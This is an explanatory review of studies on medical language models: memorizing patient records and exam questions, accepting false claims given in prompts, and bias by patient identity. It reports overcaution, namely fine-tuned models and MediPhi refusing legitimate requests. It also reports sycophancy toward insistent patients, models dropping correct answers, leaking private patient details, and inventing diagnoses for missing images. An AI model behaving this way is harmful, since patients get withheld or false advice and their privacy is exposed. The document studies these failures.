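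### Useful, useless and harmful copying

Li and colleagues call copying beneficial when the model accurately recalls medical knowledge, such as a drug's adverse effects or the criteria for a diagnosis, so a high rate of copying isn't necessarily bad. A nurse who asks how to treat severe malaria is well served by the current guideline word for word, because a paraphrase might change a dose. But a model may also reproduce a guideline that is no longer in force or doesn't apply in the nurse's country.

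Copying is uninformative when the copied text is boilerplate. The team read 400 of the 50-token passages that Meditron-7B had copied from guidelines, and 192 were identical disclaimers, such as a notice from the medical website WikiDoc that it is "not a tool for any form of healthcare delivery". Without the disclaimers, the model's rate of 50-token copying from guidelines would be about 5% instead of 9%.

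Harmful copying includes private details from patient records. It also includes memorized exam material, which can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is.

### What models reveal from patient records

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on the records of 10,000 emergency admissions at Yale New Haven Health to see what happens when a hospital trains a model on its own records. The model learned to list a patient's diagnoses from the history and laboratory results. Its first diagnosis was right for 54.8% of new patients, up from 48.6% before fine-tuning. But when the team prompted it with the openings of the training records, it regenerated 3,192 items of protected health information, the US legal term for health information that can identify a patient.

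Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. The names are more worrying, because a model can sometimes guess an age. The team also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the records and found 128 sensitive items. Software for detecting protected information had missed 30 of them, though 23 of those gave only the patient's sex. The other 98 fell outside the standard definition of protected information and included histories of substance use and details about relatives. Removing names and dates before training would therefore help but leave some sensitive material in place.

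Stopping training early doesn't fully prevent copying. In a second model trained on the same records, copying had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, but diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

Someone seeking private information about a patient rarely has the opening of the patient's record. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested what such a person could extract using more ordinary knowledge. They continued the pretraining of Qwen3.5-9B, an open Chinese model, on 378,035 notes from 192 small American family practices, then prompted it to write notes about particular patients. Given only public facts such as age, sex and occupation, the model copied about 5% of its text from the patient's real notes. When the prompt contained what might appear in an appointment reminder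 (name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and location), 96% of the notes it wrote included at least one copied 30-token run. Those notes each drew on nearly three of the patient's real notes on average.

The model also disclosed diagnoses. Ronaghi and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a condition ranks above one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. Given the appointment details, the AUROC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. It was about 0.3 lower for similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, so the model was mostly recalling records rather than inferring diagnoses from age and sex. The scores cover only the generated notes that mentioned the condition, about a third of the notes for each condition across all prompt types.

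Counting copied runs of text can overstate the harm. In the notes generated from appointment details, 36% of the copied tokens were template text, such as lists of symptoms the patient doesn't have. It can also miss harm, because a model's output can reveal that someone has HIV in words that appear nowhere in the record. These results come from a demanding test, in which the researchers trained on identifiable notes, chose only patients with sensitive diagnoses, and tested a base model. Later training might suppress the copying or make the model more responsive to requests for private information.

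The risk may also differ between demographic groups. Ronaghi and colleagues point out that software for removing identifying details works less well for some groups, so more of those patients' details stay in the training data.

### Why small, repetitive collections favour copying

Li and colleagues attribute the high rates of copying to uniform and limited datasets. General models learn from text in many styles, while developers of medical models often have to combine a few closely related collections. This explanation fits the results for Meditron, which was trained on 46,000 guidelines and 16.1 million research abstracts and copied about twenty times as often from the guidelines as from the abstracts. But the two collections differ in more than size, and the team didn't vary size or uniformity separately, so the explanation remains an inference.

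An experiment outside medicine supports part of it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, inserted artificial 100-token passages into the training data of four small models, along with altered copies of each passage. They then measured how reliably they could tell from a model's probabilities that it had trained on the original passage. A copy with 10 tokens replaced improved detection at least 60% as much as an exact copy did, and a copy with half its tokens replaced improved it 13–19% as much.

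Medical notes contain many near-copies. If a clinic fills in the same form for every patient, a thousand notes may differ only in names, dates and blood pressures, and software that deletes exact duplicates will keep them all. Clinicians also paste old notes into new ones. In the family-practice data, 37.5% of the copied passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Ronaghi and colleagues think this pasting probably increases memorization, which would put patients with long illnesses and many visits at greater risk.

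The medical experiments used English text, so applying their results to low-resource languages is an extrapolation. A developer who wants a health model in Hausa may have only a few thousand translated sentences and will probably train on them many times. The model would likely reproduce those sentences, including any translation mistakes. Shilov and colleagues also found that memorization depends mostly on shared wording and only slightly on shared meaning. If this holds across languages, repeating a guideline in English should do little to make a model reproduce the Hausa version, because the two share few tokens.

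Scarcity alone doesn't lead to copying. A model has little chance to memorize a notice that appears only once in a huge collection. In *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues fine-tuned medical image models on private patient data. They found memorization in every combination of model and dataset, but the rarest class of image was not the most memorized. The result may not hold for text, but it is a reason not to assume that a model will copy whatever is rarest.

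### Recall and reasoning in exam questions

Since models can memorize exam material, a high exam score might reflect recall more than medical reasoning. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 100 MedQA questions and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether this was the right choice, which left 68 questions. A model that reasons its way to the original answer should choose the replacement, because the original is no longer an option.

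All six models did worse. The two trained to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, fell from 93% to 84% and from 96% to 79%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81% to 43%. With only 68 questions, the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain, and the drop for DeepSeek-R1 could plausibly be from 3 to 19 points.

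Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that models match familiar patterns. That is plausible, but the replacement also makes the questions harder. Exams often ask for the best or most likely answer, and a candidate who can't find it may reasonably choose the next best. Doctors might lose points too, but the study didn't test any.

*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) made the same kind of replacement in about 3,150 questions and tested newer models. GPT-5-mini fell from 91% to 64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 89% to 55%, although both ran on a low reasoning setting, which may have lowered their scores. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, correctly chose the replacement in only 6% of cases, when blind guessing would get 25%. Yet it answered about 70% of the questions correctly when it had to write the answer itself. Since it almost never picked "none" despite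 having much of the knowledge, a large drop on this test doesn't prove that a model had memorized the answers.

Shuffling the options tests for memorized answers more directly. A model that has memorized "C" as the answer will keep choosing C after the correct option moves to A. In *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) shuffled the options of questions that their models had answered correctly. The small models often got the shuffled questions wrong, while the large ones mostly still answered correctly. The small models did better when asked about the same content in a different form, which suggests that they had the knowledge but often relied on a remembered answer. A preference for certain letters could also explain some of the errors. Whatever the cause, these errors matter for clinics that depend on small, locally run models.

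Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested models available in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus. They removed all the answer options rather than replacing the right one, and average accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Much of that drop may come from the format, because a question that asks "which of the following" is hard to answer without the options. Cocchieri and colleagues had rewritten such questions or left them out, and in their test GPT-5-mini lost only about 5 points when it had to answer without options.

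Nananukul and Kejriwal also showed the models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded for about a quarter of the questions, which suggests that they had seen many of those questions before, though a model can also infer a question from distinctive options. The models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7 points on average with the options shown and by 15 without them.

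However, familiarity doesn't account for most of the scores. Each model answered between 56% and 71% of all the questions correctly without being able to reconstruct them. A failed reconstruction doesn't prove that a model never saw the question, and easy questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct. Current models most likely have real medical knowledge, and scores on well-known exams probably overstate it somewhat. The overstatement should matter most for questions that no published exam covers, such as how to treat a disease found mainly in one district.

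## Planted-error experiments: when models repeat false claims they are given

Researchers can test whether a model echoes a claim from its prompt without access to its training data, which makes echoing easier to test than memorization. They insert one false medical claim into a question, clinical note or patient case, leave the rest unchanged, and count how often the model accepts the claim.

A model may accept a false claim because it lacks the correct information, or it may accept the claim despite having that information. More training text on the subject should help with the first problem but may do little about the second. The number of false claims a model accepts also depends on the task, because a prompt to find mistakes in a note implies that there may be some, while a prompt to summarize the note does not.

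### False advice in hospital notes and on Reddit

Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested 20 models in more than 3.4 million runs and published the results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a summary from Mount Sinai, which led the study, describes the three sources of text. The team took real discharge notes from an American hospital and added one false recommendation to each. In one note, the false recommendation for patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus was to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". The team also collected common health myths from Reddit, and physicians wrote and checked 300 short cases.

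According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, the team presented each case once in neutral wording and ten more times, each time with a different bad argument attached. The neutral prompt asked whether the text contained anything medically incorrect. The table combines figures from Science-Based Medicine and Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*.

| Source of text | Wording of the prompt | False claims accepted |
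|---|---|---|
| All | Neutral | 32% |
| Discharge notes | Neutral | 46% |
| Reddit | Neutral | 9% |
| All | A senior clinician endorses the claim | 35% |
| All | Ignoring the claim could have serious consequences | 34% |
| All | Many people support the claim | about 12% |

Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between discharge notes and Reddit seems to support him, but the two differed in their claims as well as their style. Many websites debunk the myths that circulate on Reddit, such as the claim that taking Tylenol in pregnancy causes autism. The mistaken advice to treat a bleeding oesophagus with cold milk is more obscure and sounds harmless. The physicians' cases were also clinical in style, yet the models seldom accepted the false claims in them.

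Comparing the prompt wordings is fairer because the claim stays the same. In that comparison, a senior clinician's endorsement raised acceptance by only 3 percentage points. Most of the other bad arguments lowered it, perhaps because phrases like "everyone says this works" often accompany false claims in the training text. Clinical style probably makes models more accepting, but the study doesn't show by how much.

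Acceptance rates varied more between models than between prompts. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, accepted about 64%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% on average, which is a problem for clinics that need to run a model locally. But the mid-sized gpt-oss-20B did better than any other model that gave usable answers. Medical fine-tuning didn't help. Digital Health Insights' *AI is susceptible to authoritative-sounding false health claims, just like humans* (2026) puts the rate for medical models at 30% to 55%. The medical model MediPhi accepted 0%, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

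MediPhi's score suggests that a model can do well on the test by treating everything as suspect. When asked about faulty reasoning, models wrongly reported it in up to 62% of the neutral prompts. The test may also be too easy because it asked the models to look for errors. A clinician who asks for a summary gives no such warning, so the model may repeat even more false advice.

### Requests that contradict what a model knows

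The *Lancet Digital Health* study can't show whether a model repeated a false claim because it lacked the correct information or because it went along with the prompt. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *When helpfulness backfires* by testing information that the models could already supply. The team's earlier work had found that all five models could match the brand names of drugs to their generic names almost perfectly. The researchers then asked the models for letters that made no sense, because both names in the request meant the same drug. In an example from Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, the prompt states that Tylenol has new side effects and asks for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, which is called paracetamol in much of the world.

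GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. Llama 3 8B complied with 94% and Llama 3 70B with 58%. Some of this compliance is defensible, since a brand can have a contaminated batch when the generic version doesn't. But the models wrote the letters without raising that possibility or pointing out that the drugs were the same.

Telling the models that they could refuse raised the refusal rate to 62% for GPT-4o and 64% for GPT-4, but barely changed it for the Llama models. Adding a reminder to recall how the two names were related raised the rate to 94% for both GPT-4o and GPT-4, and to 92% for Llama 3 70B, but to only 62% for GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3 8B also refused most requests after the reminder, but usually without saying why, so a patient would not learn that the two drugs are the same. A practical drawback is that whoever writes the reminder must already know which fact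 the request gets wrong.

Fine-tuning increased refusals without a reminder. The team trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples of such requests paired with good refusals, then tested them on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the examples. Refusals rose from 12% to 100% for GPT-4o-mini and from 30% to 99% for Llama 3 8B, though only 79% and 70% of the answers gave the correct reason. The examples taught the models nothing about these drugs, so the training changed how readily the models used knowledge they already had.

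The fine-tuned models appear to have become too quick to refuse, although Chen and colleagues report otherwise. Of 20 legitimate requests, half of them based on real drug recalls, GPT-4o-mini fulfilled 15 and Llama 3 8B only 12. A clinic that needs to warn patients about a recalled drug could not rely on a model that refuses so many valid requests.

### Patients who insist on a diagnosis

A patient who has already settled on a diagnosis may repeat it throughout a conversation. Zuo, Wan and Wang simulated such patients in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026), using 1,273 exam questions from MedQA. GPT-4o-mini played the patient, and another model played the doctor and chose one of four answers after three rounds of conversation. In the neutral version, the patient described the case fully. In the other, the patient believed a wrong answer and,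 without leaving out any facts, stressed whatever supported it and played down the rest.

| Doctor model | Correct, neutral patient | Correct, insistent patient | Correct, insistent patient, o1-mini decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 63.7% |
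| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 65.8% |

The models' accuracy fell by 7 to 39 percentage points when patients insisted on a mistaken belief. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than blind guessing, but its errors tended to follow the patient's belief, which matched 81% of its wrong answers. It therefore agreed with the patient's mistake in about 61% of all consultations. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, 47% of the wrong answers matched. Zuo and colleagues compare these shares with the one-third expected by chance, but this baseline is too low because they had picked the most misleading wrong answer as the patient's belief. A model would probably choose that answer fairly often even with a neutral patient, so the loss of accuracy is the better measure of echoing.

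Lowering the temperature didn't help, and it made Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B drop another 13 points. The best of three special prompts, an instruction to consider all relevant medical aspects, recovered only 2.5 to 5.5 points. A prompt to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions made four of the six models worse.

The last column of the table shows a stronger remedy: o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, read the whole conversation and made the diagnosis. This greatly improved accuracy for every model except GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from o1-mini being better at exam questions, since accuracy also rose with neutral patients. Insistent patients still lowered the accuracy of these pairs of models by 6 to 15 points. When o1-mini conducted the conversation itself, its accuracy fell by only 2 points, from 87.2% to 85.1%. A likely explanation for the pairs' larger drop is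 that the first model had already agreed with the patient during the conversation, and o1-mini then treated its replies as a doctor's opinion.

Real patients are usually less insistent than these simulated ones, so the test is severe. Zuo and colleagues didn't test human doctors, who may also do worse when a patient plays down important symptoms.

### Why models echo

The usual explanation is preference training, which can reward a model for agreeing with its raters. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) summarizes research that traces sycophancy to this training. The fine-tuning results on drug names fit the explanation, because training on a few hundred examples of refusals largely reversed the behaviour. Zuo and colleagues warn that the problem could reinforce itself if developers train medical models on ratings from patients, who may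 reward a model for confirming their mistakes.

Pretraining probably contributes too. People who begin a letter by announcing a drug's side effects seldom go on to deny them, so a model trained to continue such text plausibly will tend to write as if the premise were true.

Models also treat the prompt as evidence, and usually they should. The prompt is their only source for details such as a patient's age or drug allergies, and retrieval works only if they use the documents they receive. But this also leads them to accept false documents. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gave five models a document that contradicted a fact, and most followed the document at least 95% of the time, even when the fact was well known. *Task Matters* (2025) found that telling models to rely on their own knowledge didn't fully stop them from using a supplied passage, though implausible passages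 misled them less. The effect of plausibility may be another reason the models rejected Reddit myths more often than the cold-milk advice.

### Echoing when facts are rare

If a model's answer depends on both the prompt and its own knowledge, it should repeat the prompt's claims more often on subjects it knows less about. General-knowledge tests support this. *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) found that models relied mostly on the supplied text for obscure subjects and more on memory as subjects became better known. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, all five models were less likely to follow a false document when the fact was famous, and the pattern was clearer when a model had already given its own answer.

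In another experiment, published in 2025, Mount Sinai researchers put made-up medical terms into patient cases. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds*, chatbots often accepted the terms and described the nonexistent conditions in detail. A one-sentence warning that the information might be inaccurate reduced these errors. Made-up terms are an extreme case of scarce data, because the training text contains nothing about them. A model trained on no text about a real but very rare disease has little basis for distinguishing it from a made-up one, so it may also accept and elaborate on a misspelled or mistaken diagnosis in a note about a rare disease.

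Models can echo false claims about common drugs as well as rare ones. Chen and colleagues chose their 50 drugs from five levels of frequency in training text, and the GPT models complied with every request. Scarcity therefore couldn't have increased their compliance.

### Echoing in low-resource languages

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the effect of language. The researchers gave six open models statements of opinion in 38 languages, on topics from entertainment to illegal activities. Each statement came with two prewritten replies, one agreeing and one disagreeing or refusing. They recorded which reply the model assigned a higher probability, averaged over the reply's tokens. The table shows how often that was the agreeing reply. "Low-resource" here includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, and the last column covers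 five languages, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are nearly absent from fine-tuning data.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Nearly absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

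Agreement rose at nearly every step towards languages with scarcer data. Shah and colleagues suggest this happens because models split words in these languages into many small tokens, so what they learned about disagreeing, mostly in English, doesn't carry over. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, which split Indian scripts more efficiently, showed almost no gap for the low-resource group. But their developers had also trained them more in those languages, so the comparison can't show that the splitting was the cause.

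Random guessing could be a simpler explanation for most of the high figures in the table. They are close to 50%, the rate at which a model that understood neither reply would pick the agreeing one. Mistral's rise from 28% to 57% could therefore mean that it had stopped distinguishing between the replies, not that it had become more sycophantic. But chance alone doesn't explain why some models agreed with over 70% of statements on dangerous topics in languages like Khmer and Lao.

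Pokharel and Agrawal tested whether models give up answers they had right, which distinguishes yielding to pressure from not knowing the answer. They asked three models multiple-choice questions in six well-resourced languages, then challenged each answer with remarks such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Qwen 2.5 7B was most accurate in English but abandoned 63–64% of its correct answers there. In Japanese, its least accurate language, it abandoned only 10–25%. In the opinion test, however, the same model had agreed more in scarcer languages. If preference training teaches agreement and is mostly in English, a model could well yield most in English.

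Newer models seem to yield less. GPT-5.4 mini, the most recent model in the test, gave up 21–23% of its correct answers on average, and the differences between languages were fairly small. Asking the models to translate the question into English and reason in English before answering reduced yielding by 16 to 34 percentage points. Yielding sometimes helped, since when a model changed a wrong first answer, the new answer was right 40–45% of the time.

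Neither experiment focused on medicine. *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find and correct mistakes in clinical cases in English, Arabic and Chinese, and found notable gaps in performance, particularly outside English. A model that overlooks a mistake is likely to repeat it, but the test didn't measure that. The CLINIC benchmark's sycophancy scores and a set of leading questions in Hausa come closer to testing what happens when a patient states a false belief.

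For many errors that matter in low-resource settings, we can only extrapolate from these results. Suppose a nurse writes that a baby's diarrhoea comes from teething. Many medical websites reject this belief, so a good model may question it, as most models did with the Reddit myths. But if the nurse's note repeats a belief about a local plant remedy that exists in only one district, and nobody has published a correction, the model has little information that contradicts the claim and will plausibly repeat it more often.

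Translation errors are different because they often change facts about the patient rather than about medicine. If translation software drops a "not", a patient who is not allergic to penicillin is recorded as allergic. The new sentence is plausible, and medical knowledge alone would not show that it is wrong. A model could catch the error only if something else in the record contradicted it, such as an earlier course of penicillin without a reaction.

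## Controlled comparisons: how answers change with the patient's identity and setting

Researchers test for bias much as they test for echoing, by changing a detail in the prompt. For bias, they choose a detail that should make no difference to the patient's care, such as her income or how well she spells.

In 2025, Omar, Klang and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each written in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social or demographic description. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, all nine gave some groups different advice without a clinical reason. They recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients, and mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for others. They also recommended urgent care or invasive procedures more often for Black and homeless patients,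 so bias can lead to too much care as well as too little.

### Calculating a gap

In an invented example, a researcher takes 100 notes about patients with a cough and writes each one twice, once about a bank manager and once about a street vendor. Clinicians judge that 60 of the patients need a chest X-ray. The table shows how many of those 60 a model would send for one.

| | Bank manager | Street vendor | Gap |
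|---|---|---|---|
| 60 patients who need an X-ray | 54 (90%) | 45 (75%) | −15 points |
| 40 patients who don't | 10 (25%) | 5 (12.5%) | −12.5 points |
| All 100 patients | 64 (64%) | 50 (50%) | −14 points |

The demographic parity difference (DPD) compares how often the model recommends an X-ray in each group, whether or not the patients need it. The equal opportunity difference (EOD) covers only the patients who do:

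DPD = P(Ŷ = 1 | vendor) − P(Ŷ = 1 | manager) = 0.50 − 0.64 = −0.14

EOD = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, vendor) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, manager) = 0.75 − 0.90 = −0.15

Here Ŷ = 1 means that the model recommends an X-ray, and Y = 1 that the patient needs one.

Comparing how many patients lose the recommendation with how many gain it helps show whether the gap could be due to chance. Suppose that 17 patients lose it when their stated occupation is changed to street vendor, and 3 gain it. If occupation had no effect, losses and gains would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur only about three times in a thousand.

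Some gaps are medically justified. A model that predicts who will die within a year should predict death more often for 90-year-olds than for 30-year-olds. If every prediction is right, the DPD still shows a gap, but the EOD is zero. Place can matter too, since a fever calls for a malaria test in rural Uganda but usually not in Oslo. As a rule, a difference is justified if the patient's identity or setting changes the chance of a disease or the care available, and the answer changes in the right direction by about the right amount.

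### Predictions from real patient records

Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng (2024), in *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare*, measured such gaps in real records and conversations. "Low-resource" here means tasks with few examples to learn from, though the hospital records and exam questions were American. The team prompted GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B to reason step by step, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on at most 5,000 examples per task. They also made GPT-4 into an agent that searched the web for guidelines, condensed the top ten results into a short guide, and used the guide to answer. The table shows accuracy on the six tasks.

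| Task | Guessing | GPT-4, prompted | Llama 3, fine-tuned | GPT-4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 50% | 77% | 68% | 67% |
| Return to hospital within 90 days | 50% | 55% | 48% | 53% |
| Reaching a weekly exercise goal | 50% | 77% | 70% | 70% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis from a chat with a "neighbour" | 33% | 41% | 49% | 37% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis from a complaint to a "landlord" | 33% | 38% | 41% | 37% |
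| Exam questions about particular ethnic groups | 20% | 69% | 71% | 87% |

These tests compare different patients rather than two versions of the same patient, so the groups might differ in how ill they were. Zhou and colleagues limited this problem by choosing samples in which each outcome was about equally common in every group. A perfect model would then have a DPD near zero. The prompted models predicted survival, or no return to hospital, 8 to 12 percentage points less often for Black patients than for White ones. Among patients who actually survived, the gap was about 4 points. Gaps between women and men were mostly smaller. It is hard to say whom such a gap harms, because a hospital might respond to a high predicted risk by providing extra care or by giving up on treatment.

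Stating the patient's demographics in the prompt shrank GPT-4's racial gap on hospital returns from 10.5 to 7.1 points but widened Llama 3's from 9 to 27. Omitting demographics doesn't guarantee that a model ignores them, because it may infer them. GPT-4 guessed the speaker's race correctly in 75–79% of the psychiatric conversations, where chance would give 50%. Llama 3 was correct in 60–62% and gave stereotyped reasons, such as the speaker's anger about a leaking pipe. It also cited supposed features of African American English that an expert on the dialect rejected. Zhou and colleagues could not tell whether such guesses influenced the diagnoses.

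Llama 3 had no racial gap on the psychiatric tasks, but only because it diagnosed everyone with schizophrenia, including the healthy volunteers. A gap should therefore be interpreted together with accuracy.

Access to guidelines helped most with the exam questions. Without it, GPT-4 got 84% right on questions about White patients and 60–68% on questions about other groups, while the agent scored 86–88% for every group. The questions differed between groups. In at least one case the agent's search also found an exam-preparation site, so it may have closed the gap partly by looking up answers. On the real records and conversations, the agent was less accurate than GPT-4 was without the search. Its racial gap in predicting deaths nearly disappeared, but its gap in predicting returns to hospital grew slightly, to 12 points. In one case it read a sound guideline on schizophrenia, then mistook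 the broken sentences of ordinary speech for symptoms and misdiagnosed a patient who had bipolar disorder.

### How patients write

Spelling and tone can also reveal who wrote a message. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered 61 messages about cancer and 147 health questions from Reddit in nine ways. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the language uncertain or dramatic, added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or put everything in lower or upper case. Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, answered each version. Llama 3 8B then labelled whether each answer advised home care, a visit to a clinician, or a resource such as a laboratory test.

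With every alteration, the models changed their advice on home care 5 to 13 percentage points more often than when they answered the original message again. They moved patients to home care more often, and mistaken moves, judged by clinicians' answers, rose by about 4 points. Dramatic language had the largest effect, but it may make symptoms sound different, and a doctor might reasonably respond to that. Extra spaces, which have no medical meaning, increased mistaken moves by 3 points.

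The extra spaces also led to about 7% more errors for women than for men. After most alterations, the models were more likely to stop advising women to see a clinician, including women who needed to. Gourabathina and colleagues found similar gaps after removing all mention of gender and grouping patients by the gender the model guessed. The groups may have written about different things, so the guess itself may not be the cause. People who write in a second language or aren't used to computers probably make more typos, so advice that changes with a typo will be less reliable for them.

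Newer models respond to wording too, though more subtly. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 low-risk questions, on topics such as the age limits for the HPV vaccine, in wording that suggested high or low health literacy. They also varied the language (English or Chinese), the formality and the framing, which produced 4,320 prompts. Five models answered all the prompts, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But every model left out more when the wording suggested low literacy, by an average of 0.12 points on a five-point scale for missing information. Informal wording did not affect completeness, and answers to Chinese prompts were slightly more complete than those to English prompts.

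The effect of literacy is small compared with the 0.8-point difference between the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the worst, Llama 3.3 70B. The prompts may explain part of the effect, since the high-literacy versions gave clearer details, which could have led to fuller answers. Still, the people who got less information probably knew the least to begin with. Instructing the models to keep the medical content the same for everyone reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's omission score by 8% but slightly increased DeepSeek's.

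### Stereotyped patients and invented diagnoses

Researchers can also reverse the comparison by naming a disease and seeing what patient a model describes. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 vignettes about Americans, covering 18 conditions, and compared the patients with US health statistics. For example, if 40% of Americans with HIV were Black but 60% of a model's HIV patients were, the error would be +20 percentage points.

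The median error for Black patients was +44 points for o3-mini and +31 for DeepSeek-R1, both of which were trained to reason at length. An earlier team found +15 for GPT-4, which was not. At least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 12 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figures came from different prompts, so reasoning may not have made the errors worse, but it clearly didn't eliminate them. In a sample of 20 vignettes, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning often described a disease as "more prevalent in" some group without giving figures.

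Each vignette may be reasonable by itself. If 55% of people with a disease are women, a model that always picks the most typical patient will write only about women. Consistent with this, both models exaggerated the share of whichever sex has the disease more often. Such vignettes could still mislead medical students who learn from them, but they don't prove that the same associations distort a diagnosis when the model is given a patient's symptoms.

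An experiment with missing images comes closer to showing that. Vision-language models accept images as well as text. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) told three of them that an image was attached when none was, gave the patient's age, sex and race, and asked for a diagnosis. The table shows the most common diagnosis and how often it appeared in 100 runs.

| Patient | Missing image | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
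|---|---|---|---|
| Not described | Chest X-ray | None | Pneumonia, 7% |
| Black man, 32 | Chest X-ray | Sarcoidosis, 43% | Sarcoidosis, 77% |
| White man, 32 | Chest X-ray | None | Collapsed lung, 54% |
| Not described | Skin mole | None | Harmless mole, 16% |
| White man, 65 | Skin mole | Melanoma, 94% | Melanoma, 40% |
| Black man, 65 | Skin mole | None | Harmless growth, 58% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro invented a diagnosis in at most about 6% of runs. In one answer, Claude diagnosed a 32-year-old Black woman with "Sarcoidosis (suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern)". These answers are hallucinations whose content depends on the patient's group. They also partly echo the prompt, which falsely claimed that there was an image.

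Vohra points out that sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common among Black Americans, and melanoma among older White men, so the experiment can't separate prejudice from knowledge of who gets which disease. But sarcoidosis is rare in every group, so the difference in prevalence can't justify diagnosing it in 77% of young Black men who have had an X-ray.

In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma answers, the explanation included a warning that there was no image, but the diagnosis field still contained melanoma. Software that copies only that field into a record would leave out the warning. When Vohra wrote "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole", Claude never diagnosed melanoma, while GPT-5.4's answers hardly changed. A tester who tried only one wording could easily draw the wrong conclusion about Claude.

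More recent models also report things an image doesn't show. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra still reported the erased lesion in 59% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 52% and Gemini 4 Argon in 41%. A small model trained on such edited images reported it in 10%. A clinic with an unreliable connection would have particular reason to test for this, because a patient's details may arrive without the scan.

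### Countries and local treatments

Changing the patient's country tests whether a model adapts to the setting or just reacts to the country's name. Munira and Kabir (2026), in *Does Country Matter?*, gave two small models the records of people screened for kidney disease in Bangladesh. They picked the 156 people whom both models had classified correctly and changed only the country in the prompt. Qwen3 8B identified all 65 people with the disease when the country was Bangladesh, India, Canada or the United States, but only 50 when it was Norway or Iceland and 51 when it was Afghanistan. Mistral 7B's answers barely changed, except that it wrongly diagnosed 20 of the 91 healthy people when the country was the United Arab Emirates.

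Kidney disease is more common in some countries than in others, which could justify some change, but the results didn't match those differences. Qwen3 found fewer cases for Tonga, where the disease is relatively common, than for Finland, where it is much rarer. The drop probably overstates the harm, because the researchers chose only people whom the models had classified correctly when they were described as Bangladeshi. Changing the country could therefore introduce errors but not correct any.

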